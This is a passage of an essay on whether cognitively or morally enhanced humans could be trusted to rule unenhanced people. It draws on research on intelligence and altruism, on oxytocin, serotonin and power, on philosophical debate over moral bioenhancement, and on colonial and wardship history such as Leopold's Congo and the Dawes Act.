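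In one of the four unfavourable studies, people played a prisoner's dilemma only once. Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013), in *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game*, had predicted that more intelligent players would better understand that an anonymous partner could never reciprocate. Together with the repeated games, this suggests that intelligence helps people see when cooperation will benefit them. But an experiment that Proto and colleagues describe fits that explanation less well. In a trust game, one player can send money to a second, who may then send some back. More intelligent people sent more in the first role, though under the standard theory selfish players should send nothing. In the second role, they sent back more to generous partners and less to stingy ones.

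How students behave when playing for small sums may be a poor guide to how people behave elsewhere. Elinder and Erixson therefore studied about 1.2 million Swedish men who had taken an intelligence test at 18 or 19, when military enlistment was compulsory. Official records showed whether each man later gave at least 200 kronor (about 20 dollars) to a major charity in a four-year period, whether he voted in the 2009 European election, and whether his household had a car that could run on a cleaner fuel. They also compared 5,890 pairs of male twins, which removes many effects of family and upbringing, and some effects of genes.

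| Behaviour | Increase per standard deviation of intelligence, all men | Increase per standard deviation, within twin pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 41% | 26% |
| Voting | 30% | 11% |
| Having a cleaner car | 14% | 13% |

A standard deviation is about 15 IQ points. The figures are relative increases, so the 41 per cent for charity means a rise of 7.1 percentage points from about 17 per cent. The relationship shrank considerably for charity and voting when Elinder and Erixson compared twins, which suggests that family background explained part of it. The result for cars was barely statistically significant. In a separate survey of 581 men, those who scored a standard deviation higher on the test rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic.

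Elinder and Erixson reached the same main conclusions in the version they published in 2025. They think intelligence probably has a direct effect on these behaviours. In their 2023 paper, they said income, education and family situation explained little of the relationship. But in Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), Erixson gives education an important role alongside intelligence.

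This is the best evidence that intelligence goes with altruism towards strangers, and it counts against the idea that clever people are generous only when they expect something back. But all three behaviours require fairly little sacrifice. Someone can give 20 dollars to charity without missing it. People also vote partly to protect their own interests. The records show that more intelligent men were more likely to make a small sacrifice, but a ruler might have to make a large one.

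Empathy may explain part of the relationship. PsyPost's *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds* (2020) describes research in which more intelligent people were better at taking another person's perspective and felt more concern for others, which helped account for their greater helpfulness. Skill at taking someone's perspective could help a kind ruler notice what the unenhanced needed, but it could also help an unkind ruler manipulate them.

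Catharine Gale and colleagues (2007) studied vegetarianism, a choice that benefits animals, which can never return the favour. They compared the IQ scores of 8,170 British people at age 10 with whether they were vegetarian at 30. About 4.5 per cent said they were, although a third of those ate fish or chicken. The odds of being vegetarian were 38 per cent higher for each additional standard deviation of childhood IQ. After they adjusted for sex, social class and qualifications, the figure fell to 20 per cent.

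People also avoid meat for their health, or because their friends do, and the study cannot separate these reasons from concern for animals. The effect is also small, since odds that are 20 per cent higher would raise the share of vegetarians from 4.5 to about 5.4 per cent. The great majority of highly intelligent people in the study ate animals.

Intelligence is also only one of many traits that could matter. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of personality and behaviour in games like these. Average correlations between individual traits and generous or cooperative behaviour ran from −0.18 to 0.26, and even a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation between people. Many of the traits that mattered most concerned whether someone would exploit others if given the chance. Rulers chosen for intelligence alone could therefore include many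 with no special reluctance to exploit anyone.

### Family, favours and outsiders

Evolutionary biology has two standard explanations of why people help others, and neither gives much reason to expect rulers to care about powerless outsiders. The first is kin selection, which the British biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964. A gene that makes people help their relatives can spread if the relatives tend to carry copies of it. This requires that rb > c, where c is the helper's loss in reproductive success, b is the relative's gain and r is how closely they are related. Full siblings have an r of 1/2, so a gene for helping a sister can spread if she gains more than twice what the helper loses.

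Kin selection would give the unenhanced some protection at first, because the first enhanced people would have unenhanced parents and brothers, and friendship would help protect their old schoolfriends and the children of those friends. The family ties would weaken quickly if the two groups stopped having children together. The great-grandchildren of an enhanced woman and her unenhanced brother would be third cousins, with a relatedness (r) of 1/128, and most people today could not name their third cousins.

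The second explanation is reciprocity. The American biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that helping unrelated people can benefit the helper if they are likely to help in return. Helping a stranger in public can also build a reputation, since people who see it may trust the helper more. Elinder and Erixson also mention the theory that generosity signals ability, because people who can give things away must be good at getting them. Enhanced people might compete to look generous to one another, and the unenhanced could benefit from that. But the enhanced would give whatever looked impressive, so they might build a grand hospital when the unenhanced needed drains.

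Reciprocity does little to protect the powerless, as Hume saw. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but rules of justice would not restrain us and they could own nothing against our will, so our compassion would be their only protection. Enhanced rulers might see the unenhanced this way.

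Yet people do help strangers who can never repay them, and many do it anonymously. A feeling can extend beyond the situations it evolved for. Parents probably evolved to respond to a crying baby because it was usually their own, but most adults who hear a baby crying on a train want somebody to comfort it. Singer suggested that ethical reasoning might have spread in a similar way, as a side effect of intelligence. As Elinder and Erixson explain, intelligence and altruism could evolve together if intelligence helped people survive and reproduce more than altruism hindered them.

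If altruism arose in humans as a side effect of intelligence, more intelligence might bring more of it. But altruism could also depend on other features of the human brain that an enhancement would not change. For example, a drug that improved memory and planning might not affect whatever makes an adult respond to a crying baby.

### Who would get enhancements first

The character of enhanced rulers would depend on both who became enhanced and how enhancement changed them. If companies sold enhancements at a high price, the rich would get most of them at first. That might not be a disaster, since a large meta-analysis described in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) found that people of higher social class were slightly more likely to act generously or cooperatively.

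Ambition seems more worrying than wealth. In *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy*, Prince (2026) argues that people want cognitive enhancement largely because their societies reward intelligence and productivity with money and status. Some may want it only to avoid falling behind. Neither motive suggests unusual kindness, and the first suggests that some people who sought enhancement would be unusually eager to get ahead. Early enhancements would probably also be risky, which would discourage people who were content with their lives.

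Other early users would have different reasons. Doctors would probably try new brain implants on patients before healthy people. Racine, Sattler and Boehlen (2021), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, suggest that others might expect surgeons to use enhancements for a complicated operation, or pilots for a difficult flight, and blame them if they refused. These users might be more conscientious than ambitious. Surveys do not yet show which kind of user would be more common. Prince reports estimates of present use among healthy people from 2 to 45.6 per cent, and Racine and colleagues say that researchers still know little about users' motives or how enhancement affects their behaviour towards others.

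Parents would choose genetic enhancement for embryos, so it would not directly select ambitious users. But ambitious parents might be the most eager to choose it, and they would pass on some of their dispositions through genes and upbringing. Prince notes that nobody has shown that editing genes can raise human intelligence, partly because so many genes affect it.

Jefferson and colleagues consider the danger that one group would monopolise cognitive enhancement and use its political skill for its own benefit. They reply that governments could spread enhancements more evenly. They also argue that if more intelligent people are more cooperative and tolerant, society should gain something even when only one group is enhanced, because different groups often want the same things, such as a well-run economy. This is plausible while the enhanced and the unenhanced depend on the same economy, but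 their interests would overlap less as they came to live differently. Jefferson and colleagues would not enhance only political leaders, partly because voters would need to be clever enough to notice if those leaders became corrupt.

### From small differences to large ones

The studies compare people who differ by perhaps 20 or 30 IQ points, a much smaller gap than the one Wikler imagined. We can learn little about a gap as wide as his by extending the Swedish figures in a straight line. If each standard deviation of intelligence added 7.1 percentage points to the chance of giving to charity, about 60 per cent of people six standard deviations above average would give. At twelve standard deviations the figure would pass 100 per cent, so the relationship must change somewhere, but nobody knows whether it would level off or reverse.

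The cause of someone's intelligence may matter too. Elinder and Erixson point out that children who grow up in privileged places are less exposed to lead and air pollution, and that a good upbringing might improve both their intelligence and their behaviour. Comparing twins controls for many such influences, but even twins can have different illnesses, teachers and friends. If one of these made a twin both cleverer and kinder, a pill that made him cleverer might not make him kinder.

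Following the same people as their abilities change would help. Elinder and Erixson cite a study by James (2011), which found that elderly Americans gave less to charity as their mental abilities declined. That fits the idea that intelligence supports generosity, but people who are losing their memory may also forget to donate, or may be saving for a nursing home. A better test would be to raise people's intelligence and then measure how much they gave up for strangers who could do nothing in return.

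Even that test would not show how power affects altruism. The Swedish donors did not govern the people their money helped and could not take those people's land. The more intelligent students in Warwick faced partners who could retaliate. Great differences in intelligence might also weaken empathy, as Douglas notes. A woman who is a little cleverer than her neighbour can still enjoy his jokes, ask him for advice and imagine being in his place, and much ordinary kindness may depend on being able to do these things.

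## Would moral enhancement make rulers benevolent?

Greater intelligence might not change a ruler's feelings for her subjects, or might even weaken them, so some philosophers would change those feelings directly. This seems to address the concern of sceptics about power even if they are right that unchecked rulers fail their subjects because of what the rulers want. Someone could change those desires before giving the rulers power.

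### Two proposals

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who devised the God machine, have argued since 2008 for strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. They were worried about human survival rather than guardians. A small group of terrorists with modern weapons could kill millions, and preventing disastrous climate change requires people to make sacrifices for strangers. Persson and Savulescu doubt that people as they are will manage either problem, and they would add drugs or genetic changes to moral education if these proved safe and effective. Sparrow points out in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* (2014) that a voluntary programme would fail, because terrorists would be unlikely to sign up and people who leave others to protect the climate would also leave others to take the drug.

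Thomas Douglas made a narrower proposal in *Moral Enhancement* (2008), which was to weaken emotions that interfere with acting well, such as racial aversion or an impulse to violence. People don't need to agree on a complete account of good character to accept this, since nearly everyone thinks that weakening these emotions would usually make people behave better.

The two proposals suit different rulers. Douglas's proposal might help a guardian who despised the unenhanced or lost her temper with them, but it would do little for one who felt nothing about them. She would need more altruism, possibly much more. In the earlier example, a ruler who could drive his subjects off the land gave a weight *a* to each unit of their income. If he could earn 40 from the land without them, he would let them stay only if *a* was at least 3/8. If he could earn 90, *a* would have to be at least 9/10. A ruler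 who started at 1/4 would therefore need 1.5 times as much concern for them in the first case and 3.6 times as much in the second. A stronger sense of justice might protect his subjects better, because he might refuse to evict them however much the land could earn, but he might also think it just to give land to whoever could use it best.

Crutchfield, in *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, argues that people with greatly enhanced morals would put our interests ahead of their own. Crutchfield predicts their conduct from that of the best people we know, such as Leopold Socha, a former thief and sewer inspector who kept Jewish families alive in the sewers of Lvov in 1943 and 1944, risking his life to bring them food and medicine. Anyone morally better than Socha should be at least as devoted to others, so Agar's fear that post-persons would experiment on us would be mistaken. Crutchfield adds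 that post-persons might step in when people were unknowingly damaging their own interests, which would be paternalistic.

Socha really did use unchecked power well, since he could have sold the families to the Germans without being punished. But the argument resembles Socrates' claim that a true ruler considers only the good of his subjects. If "morally enhanced" means "at least as good as Socha", the morally enhanced will be good to us by definition, but we still don't know whether any drug or gene can make an ordinary person that good.

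### Oxytocin and trust

Much of the early hope for such a drug rested on oxytocin, a hormone with a role in childbirth and breastfeeding. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, Kosfeld and colleagues (2005) gave volunteers a nasal spray of either oxytocin or a placebo before a trust game, in which one player sends money to another and hopes to get some back. Of the 29 senders who took oxytocin, 13 (45 per cent) sent the maximum, compared with 6 of the 29 (21 per cent) who took the placebo.

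Leng, Leng and Ludwig (2022) report in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* that the whole difference was seven people, yet the paper is the most cited on oxytocin. They also report that a 2015 review counted six failed attempts to repeat the result.

Defenders of the original finding could reply that those attempts had used different procedures. In 2005 the players had met briefly before the game, whereas in many later experiments they never saw each other. *Oxytocin and Trust* (Declerck, Boone and colleagues, 2020) describes a test designed to settle the matter. The team, which included Ernst Fehr, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, published its hypothesis and methods before collecting data and recruited 677 men in Magdeburg and Antwerp. Half inhaled 24 international units of oxytocin, the dose used in 2005, and half inhaled salt water. Some sat together in groups of eight before playing, while others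 stayed in private cubicles throughout.

Oxytocin did not increase trust among the men who had met. It seemed to increase trust among men in the cubicles who had scored low on a trust questionnaire two weeks earlier, but Declerck and colleagues had not predicted this and urged caution.

Later experiments have produced conflicting results about these distrustful men. Kroll and colleagues repeated the 2005 experiment with 211 people, then added data on 321 people from the 2020 replication. They found no effect of oxytocin on trust, and no sign that its effect depended on how trusting people were to begin with. In the combined data, any effect was too small for most laboratories to study. In August 2026 Fehr and three colleagues published a study of 359 men recruited because they had little trust in others. According to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, those who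 took oxytocin sent about 15 per cent more money than those who took the placebo. When the researchers added similar men from an earlier study, making 578 in all, the figure was nearly 17 per cent.

The 2026 study is the better test of whether oxytocin affects distrustful men, because its researchers sought out such men and stated their hypothesis in advance. Kroll and colleagues give good reason to think oxytocin has no useful effect on people in general. If both are right, it makes some unusually suspicious men a little more trusting, which is closer to correcting a deficit than to raising anyone above the normal human level.

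Willingness to trust others is also the wrong quality to look for in a guardian. Her position is like that of the second player in the 2005 experiment, who already holds the money and decides whether to give any back. Oxytocin did not make those players more generous. If a drug did increase trust, a dishonest ruler would benefit more from giving it to her subjects than from taking it herself.

### Kindness to one's own group

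A drug that made rulers kinder might make them kinder only to other enhanced people. The psychologist Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues tested whether oxytocin produces such parochial altruism. They divided men into competing groups and let them spend money to help their own group or to harm the other. *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology of parochial altruism* summarises three experiments, in which men who took oxytocin trusted and helped their own group more than men who took a placebo, but were no more hostile to the other group.

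Later work suggested that this loyalty could still hurt outsiders. In *Oxytocin Motivates Non-Cooperation in Intergroup Conflict to Protect Vulnerable In-Group Members*, De Dreu, Shalvi and colleagues (2012) varied how much a group member stood to lose if the other side refused to cooperate. Men on oxytocin became less cooperative towards the other side when vulnerable members of their own group needed protection. In another experiment, described in *The Role of Oxytocin in Antisocial Personality Disorders*, 60 men predicted coin tosses and reported their own scores, which earned money for their group, and those on oxytocin lied more.

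*Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* describes oxytocin's effects using two weights, one for the interests of a person's own group and one for the interests of outsiders. On this account, oxytocin raises the first weight and does not change the second. In one experiment, Dutch volunteers who took oxytocin said they liked the Dutch more, but their liking for a rival nationality did not change.

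Outsiders can lose from such a change even if the ruler cares about them as much as before. Suppose a ruler gives a weight of 1/2 to the income of other enhanced people and 1/4 to that of the unenhanced. She will transfer a field from an unenhanced farmer to an enhanced one if the new owner would gain more than half of what the old owner would lose. If a drug raises the first weight to 3/4, she becomes more altruistic on average, but the unenhanced become less secure because she will now transfer the field if the gain is more than a third of the loss.

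Researchers now doubt how general these findings are. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* mentions experiments in which oxytocin increased empathy for outsiders in pain, and cooperation with both insiders and outsiders when the groups were not competing. Cherki, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism*, call the results on conflict between groups inconsistent. In their experiment, 204 Israeli students played 30 rounds of a game in which pairs competed for a bonus. Men whose testosterone rose were more willing to give up money for their side, but oxytocin greatly weakened this link. Women showed no such link. Cherki and colleagues had not registered their hypotheses beforehand, and they warn that 204 people were too few to detect small effects of this kind.

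Another study, *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking*, measured the oxytocin that people's own bodies released. People whose levels had risen divided money with members of their own group and with outsiders. When the recipient could reject an offer and leave both players with nothing, they offered the two groups almost the same amount, averaging $5.24 and $5.25. When the recipient could not refuse, they gave their own group $4.34 and outsiders $3.88. If the hormone made people fairer to outsiders, it did so only when the outsiders had the power to reject an offer.

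### Serotonin and harm

The neuroscientist Molly Crockett studied whether using a drug to raise the activity of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, makes people less willing to harm others. In an experiment she and her colleagues published in 2010, volunteers judged moral dilemmas after taking a single dose of citalopram, a common antidepressant. They became less willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several, and less likely to punish another player in a game for making an unfair offer.

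In 2015 Crockett's group replaced imaginary harm with electric shocks. Volunteers chose between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The chooser always kept the money, but the shocks went to the chooser in half of the choices and to an anonymous stranger in the other half. People on a placebo gave up about 35 pence to spare themselves a shock and 44 pence to spare the stranger one. On citalopram the figures were about 60 and 73 pence. Of the 175 people in the study, 89 took citalopram or its placebo. The others took levodopa, which raises dopamine, or a placebo. Levodopa reduced the extra care that people took not to hurt a stranger.

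These results are closer to what a guardian needs, because the stranger was powerless and sparing him cost people money. But citalopram made people keener to avoid shocks to themselves as well as to the stranger. On the placebo they paid about 26 per cent more to protect the stranger than themselves, and on citalopram about 22 per cent more. The drug therefore seems to have increased their dislike of pain without making them care more about the stranger relative to themselves. Oxytocin may have a similar effect. In *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others by promoting moral emotions of guilt and shame*, people who took it were less willing than a placebo group to endorse deliberate harm in moral dilemmas.

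A strong dislike of causing harm would not always make a ruler act well. It might stop her from evicting the residents of a valley for somebody else's benefit, but it might also stop her from vaccinating a frightened child or imprisoning a murderer. Sparrow imagines a judge whose heightened empathy leads her to acquit a man she knows to be guilty. Ram-Tiktin, in *The Possible Effects of Moral Bioenhancement on Political Privileges and Fair Equality of Opportunity*, replies that a truly morally enhanced judge would weigh empathy against the duties of her office. That seems right about the ideal, but no existing drug makes people weigh values well. Pavarini, McKeown and Singh (2018), in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, argue that moral and intellectual abilities depend on each other too closely to be enhanced separately.

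Recent reviews have further lowered expectations for oxytocin. Leng and colleagues mapped 1,892 papers on oxytocin and social behaviour, then examined the most cited ones in each part of the field. They concluded that if these were the best evidence, the case for calling oxytocin a social hormone was weak. In a famous experiment, 30 people read emotions in photographs of eyes slightly better after taking oxytocin, with their average score rising from about 26 to 27 out of 36. Some later studies found no improvement, and in one people did worse. Leng and colleagues suspect that researchers are reluctant to admit that their results contradict a well-known paper.

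Single doses of some drugs can shift some choices for an hour or two, in some people and settings. Suppose, generously, that a drug raised a ruler's concern for his subjects by 17 per cent, the largest figure from the new trust study. In the example of the land, the weight he gives their interests would rise from 0.25 to about 0.29, and he would evict them if he could earn more than 35, rather than 33, without them. None of these experiments tested whether any drug makes a person kinder for years, or gave one to anyone with real power over others.

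### What power does to people

Having power might undo whatever good an enhancement did. For *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) paid volunteers to play games in which a leader decided how much money she and her followers received. Some options gave the leader more money but cost her followers more than she gained. In the first experiment, with 478 people, the researchers varied the number of followers and the number of options. Leaders with more followers or more options took more for themselves.

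The second experiment, with 240 people, followed leaders through repeated decisions. Those who scored as honest on a personality test behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Leaders took the most when they had both a lot of power and high testosterone. This suggests that selecting or enhancing honest people may not produce good rulers.

Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found a more hopeful pattern in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* They measured "moral identity", meaning how important it is to someone's self-image to be caring, fair, honest and so on. In the laboratory, some people wrote about a time when they had power and others about an ordinary day, and then everyone decided how much to take from a shared pool. Compared with those who wrote about an ordinary day, people who wrote about power took more if their moral identity was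 weak and less if it was strong. A survey of working adults showed a similar pattern. Their explanation is that feeling powerful made people with a weak moral identity pay less attention to the moral side of a decision and people with a strong one pay more.

If power brings out a person's existing character, the timing of moral enhancement matters a great deal. If someone strengthened a future ruler's moral identity before she took office, power might then make her better. This gives moral enhancement some support, because a modest change in character could have a growing effect once she started to rule.

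This support is limited, though. DeCelles and colleagues measured moral identity but did not alter it, so something related to it, such as a religious upbringing, may have made the difference. Writing about power for a few minutes is also very different from having it. When Bendahan and colleagues gave people actual control over money, honesty had less effect on their behavior over time. The studies may disagree because honesty and moral identity are different traits, or because remembering power is different from using it.

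Neither experiment lasted long or involved much money, and the leaders could not become attached to their followers or hear years of flattery. Real power might therefore corrupt people either more or less than the experiments suggest. A person with a strong moral identity may also still think that some people don't deserve care. The planters who shocked James Mill's readers, for example, presumably thought of themselves as decent gentlemen. A ruler who is proud of her goodness may even find it harder than others to admit she has done harm.

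### Would the morally enhanced deserve to rule?

If moral enhancement did work, it could lead to guardianship even if nobody intended it. Sparrow doubts that it will work, but he asks what would follow if scientists could reliably identify some people as morally better than others. He does not think those people would have a higher moral status, but they would seem to have a claim to more political power.

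He gives two arguments for this claim. One extends Buchanan's point about cooperation among the cognitively enhanced. People who can completely trust one another can do without many contracts, inspectors and courts, and so achieve things that others cannot. They would have a reason to keep ordinary people out of their projects, and if these projects came to dominate the economy, ordinary people would lose much of their role in society. The other is Plato's argument that if we want government to serve the public interest, we should give it to those who care most about that interest.

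Sparrow thinks Plato's argument is hard to answer with several common defences of democracy. Some theorists value elections mainly as a way to choose between competing elites, and they could require every candidate to be morally enhanced. Others value democracy because the majority of a large group of voters is likely to be right. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly, independently of one another, their majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But voters who get their information from the same few sources do not judge independently, and if they all followed one source, the majority would be right only 60 per cent of the time. The majority of five morally enhanced judges, each independently right 90 per cent of the time, would be right about 99 per cent of the time.

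The comparison favours the enhanced less if their judgements are not independent either. People who had received the same treatment from the same laboratory might well share its mistakes. If all five always made the same mistakes, their majority would be right only 90 per cent of the time, and ordinary voters with varied sources of information could do better.

Ram-Tiktin denies that better character gives anyone a claim to power. She observes that we think a judge has a better character than a convicted rapist, but we don't give the judge more civil rights. The judge may send people to prison only because her office authorises it. A philosopher may invite only other philosophers to dinner, but in politics people have an equal right to take part whatever their abilities. Ram-Tiktin concludes that morally enhanced people would have to recognise this, since anyone who supported or even passively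 accepted political inequality would lack one of the most basic moral convictions.

This is a good reply if political equality is a basic moral truth, but people who favour guardians deny that it is. Sparrow had already considered that the morally enhanced might refuse special powers. He answered that if the arguments for giving them power are sound, accepting it would be right, and they would do so reluctantly, like Plato's philosophers. Ram-Tiktin's view is also awkward for anyone who wants to create benevolent guardians. If she is right, people who had been successfully morally enhanced would refuse to be guardians, though they might agree to stand for election.

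She is more worried that enhancement would work better for some people than for others, perhaps because of their genes or because they were already intelligent and sociable. Those who responded poorly would then be less likely to get positions that require good moral judgement. She compares this to medicines that cure some patients and poison others, and thinks society should look for treatments that work for everyone instead of giving up. The problem would be more serious among guardians, since a ruling class whose members qualified through their genes could easily become hereditary.

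### Who decides what counts as moral

Someone would have to choose which dispositions to strengthen, and by how much. Sparrow thinks critics sometimes exaggerate this difficulty, because almost everyone agrees that murder, rape and torture are wrong. People disagree more about character. Some cultures admire rugged independence, while others admire compassion. A woman with much more concern for strangers might neglect her own children, and a monk with a stronger sense of justice might no longer be able to live quietly in an unjust world. A state that chose between these ideals would be taking sides on how people should live.

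Ram-Tiktin borrows an answer from the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that people with different but reasonable beliefs could agree on political principles, each for their own reasons. She thinks they could agree on some virtues in the same way, and suggests tolerance. That might be enough for a mild programme for ordinary citizens. But to design a guardian, people would also have to agree on whether the guardian should give subjects what they want or what is good for them, and reasonable people disagree about that. Even tolerance is ambiguous in a guardian, because a very tolerant one might hardly intervene.

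A mistaken or dishonest science of moral enhancement could be worse than a controversial one. Sparrow thinks people who had invested heavily in moral enhancement would be slow to notice that it had failed, just as astronomers went on seeing canals on Mars for years because they expected to. Since people disagree about right and wrong, it would be hard to prove that a supposedly enhanced group was no better than anyone else. Tyrants have always said that they alone could be trusted to rule for the good of the nation, and Sparrow expects that some would welcome scientific support for that claim.

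### Telling a benevolent ruler from an actor

Most people judge a stranger's motives by her actions, especially when doing right requires a sacrifice. This is unreliable when the stranger hopes to gain total power by seeming kind. Suppose a would-be guardian could cheat her subjects out of 2 units a year but would lose her chance of absolute power if anyone found out. If absolute power is worth 100 units to her, she can behave perfectly for ten years, give up 20, and still gain 80 overall. During those years, her subjects could not distinguish her from a guardian who loved them. Giving guardians power in small steps would therefore expose only those who were too impatient or careless to keep up the pretense.

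The more the unenhanced stand to lose, the better a test of motives would have to be. In the earlier example of guardianship, guardians were worth having only if the chance that they cared was above two in three. Suppose that half of the candidates care about the unenhanced, the other half only pretend to, and 95 per cent of those who care pass the test. To meet that threshold, fewer than about 48 per cent of the pretenders could pass. If the alternative was self-rule with good advice, the chance had to be above eight in nine, so fewer than 12 per cent of the pretenders could pass. The pretenders would also be far cleverer than the unenhanced people testing them.

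A biological test might be harder to fool than an interview. Sparrow assumes that any science precise enough to enhance moral dispositions would also let scientists check whether the enhancement had worked. But a blood test can show that someone has taken a drug without showing that she cares about anybody. To find out which brain states go with real benevolence, scientists would first need a group of people they knew to be benevolent when nobody could punish them, and they would have to identify that group by its behaviour. They might do this by observing thousands of small decisions that people believed were secret. But they could not learn whether a brain state that predicted kindness in those decisions would also predict it in an absolute ruler unless they gave someone absolute power.

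Guardians would also have to stay as benevolent as they were when tested. A drug wears off, and a ruler whom nobody can overrule can stop taking it. A benevolent ruler might have good reason to continue, because she would not want to start neglecting her subjects. But she would have to still care about them each time a dose was due, and the behavior of the leaders in Bendahan's study suggests that power can gradually weaken good dispositions. A permanent genetic change would remove the temptation to stop, but it would also make it impossible to correct a guardian whose designers had given her the wrong values.

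Whoever designed, supplied and tested the enhancements would have much of the power that people thought they were giving to the guardians. A company that could strengthen a ruler's concern for the unenhanced could presumably also strengthen her loyalty to the company, and if its own scientists ran the tests, outsiders might never find out. Sparrow allows that a democracy might decide on moral enhancement by a vote. The unenhanced could insist on choosing the designers and paying rival laboratories to check the work. They would have to arrange this before the guardians took office, and they could enforce it afterwards only if they had kept some power of their own.

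## Empires, wardship and slavery as claims of guardianship

Kings, colonial officials and slaveholders have held nearly unchecked power over people who could not dismiss them, and many said they ruled for those people's good. Their conduct is only indirect evidence about enhanced rulers, because they were no more capable by nature than the people they ruled, and no morally enhanced person has yet held unchecked power. But it does show what happened when people with a great deal to gain from power called themselves guardians.

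### The Congo Free State

King Leopold II of Belgium acquired a colony more than seventy times the size of his kingdom by promising to help its people. At a conference he held in Brussels in 1876, he described opening central Africa to civilisation as a crusade worthy of a century of progress. In 1884 and 1885 the United States and the main European powers recognised his organisation as a government, and at a conference in Berlin the powers pledged to care for Africans' "moral and material well-being" and to help end slavery. Leopold had already privately told his ambassador in London that he wanted a slice of "this magnificent African cake".

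Leopold II ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession until 1908 and never went there. The Belgian parliament had no authority over it, and he had his own army. He claimed for the state all land that Africans were not visibly living on or farming, so the wild rubber and ivory from that land belonged to him or to companies he licensed.

When the price of rubber rose in the 1890s, Leopold's officials and the companies set rubber quotas for each village. Soldiers held women hostage until the men brought in enough, and cut hands off corpses, and sometimes off living people, to prove they had not wasted cartridges. Leopold's own commission confirmed many of the abuses in 1905. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so estimates of the deaths vary widely. The American writer Adam Hochschild, in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), thinks murder, hunger, disease and a falling birth rate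 may have halved the population, a loss of about ten million people. Other historians think the records are too poor to support any such figure.

Incentives explain most of this. Agents earned bonuses for rubber, and Leopold had a reason to hurry, because new plantations in Asia would soon lower the price. Unlike a stationary bandit, he therefore had little financial reason to protect his subjects. He did fight the Swahili-Arab slave traders in the eastern Congo, as he had promised, but they were also his rivals for ivory.

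Leopold's private letter suggests that he was never a guardian, so the Congo is not evidence that power corrupted a kind ruler. His public promises revealed little about his intentions, and even diplomats and missionaries who had dealt with him for years believed him.

### Mill's exception for "barbarians"

John Stuart Mill was almost certainly sincere. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that nobody may coerce a competent adult for his own good, but he excluded children and peoples he thought could not yet improve through free discussion. "Despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians," he wrote, provided it aims at their improvement and achieves it. Like Wikler's argument, this treats competence as a threshold, but it applies the threshold to societies instead of individuals.

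Mill's conditions are demanding, since a despot who means well and fails does not meet them. But Mill named nobody to judge whether a people had improved or when the despot should leave.

Mill had a stake in the answer, because he worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years. He joined in 1823, at seventeen, as his father's assistant, and eventually ran the office that drafted its instructions to India. The Company governed most of India with its own army. It answered to its shareholders and a government board in London, not to any Indian. When Parliament decided to abolish the Company, Mill wrote the petition in its defence.

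In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill warned that a people that ruled another might keep it as "a human cattle farm", and said that Englishmen who went abroad to make their fortunes needed restraining more than anyone. He wanted to separate power from profit by leaving government to trained officials who had studied the country. He thought British voters and ministers knew too little about India and would listen to the settlers.

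This is a serious answer to the problem of incentives, but it removed the temptation only from individual officials. An honest official could still spend his career working for an institution that took its income from the people he governed. The Company paid its expenses out of Indian taxes and its monopolies of salt and opium, and from 1833 its shareholders also received a guaranteed dividend of 10.5 per cent a year from those revenues.

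The results for Indians were mixed at best. The Company banned the burning of widows in 1829, as Indian reformers such as Rammohan Roy had urged, and it built some schools and canals. Famines continued to kill great numbers of people. Under an act of 1833, no Indian was to be kept out of office because of religion, birth or colour, yet none had entered the senior civil service when the Company lost power in 1858. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the despotism was preparing its subjects to govern themselves. Historians still argue about whether Indians would have fared better under their own princes, most of whom were also despots.

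Self-serving judgement and not hearing complaints from Indians explain Mill's position better than greed does. He never visited India, and he did not apply to Indians the argument he made about British workers who had no vote. His father's warning about rulers who call their subjects incapable fitted the East India Company, which employed them both. But Mill did care about colonial cruelty. After troops under Governor Eyre of Jamaica killed more than 400 people in 1865, he spent years trying to have Eyre prosecuted.

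### Wards of the United States

In 1831 Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Native American tribes were to the United States much as a ward is to his guardian. Courts normally supervise guardians, but in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court let Congress break a treaty that protected tribal land, and said courts must presume that Congress had acted in good faith. Many Native Americans were not citizens until 1924, and some states kept them from voting for decades after that.

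Congress used this power to break up the reservations. The General Allotment Act of 1887 gave each head of a family 160 acres, and smaller plots to others. The government was to hold the plots in trust for twenty-five years so that nobody could cheat the new owners out of them. It could also buy the remaining land from the tribes and open it to settlers. Many of the act's supporters were church people who sincerely believed that private farms would make Native Americans prosperous. Senator Henry Dawes, who sponsored it, complained that the Cherokee lacked selfishness, which he considered the basis of civilisation. But in 1880 a minority of a House committee had called an earlier bill's benefits to Indians a pretext for getting their land.

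Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. Roughly two thirds of the loss was land that tribes gave up or the government opened as "surplus", and most of the rest was land that individual owners sold or forfeited. In Wikler's argument, being judged competent frees a ward. From 1906 officials could declare an owner competent and end the trust early, but he then had to pay tax on the land and could sell it, and many owners soon lost theirs.

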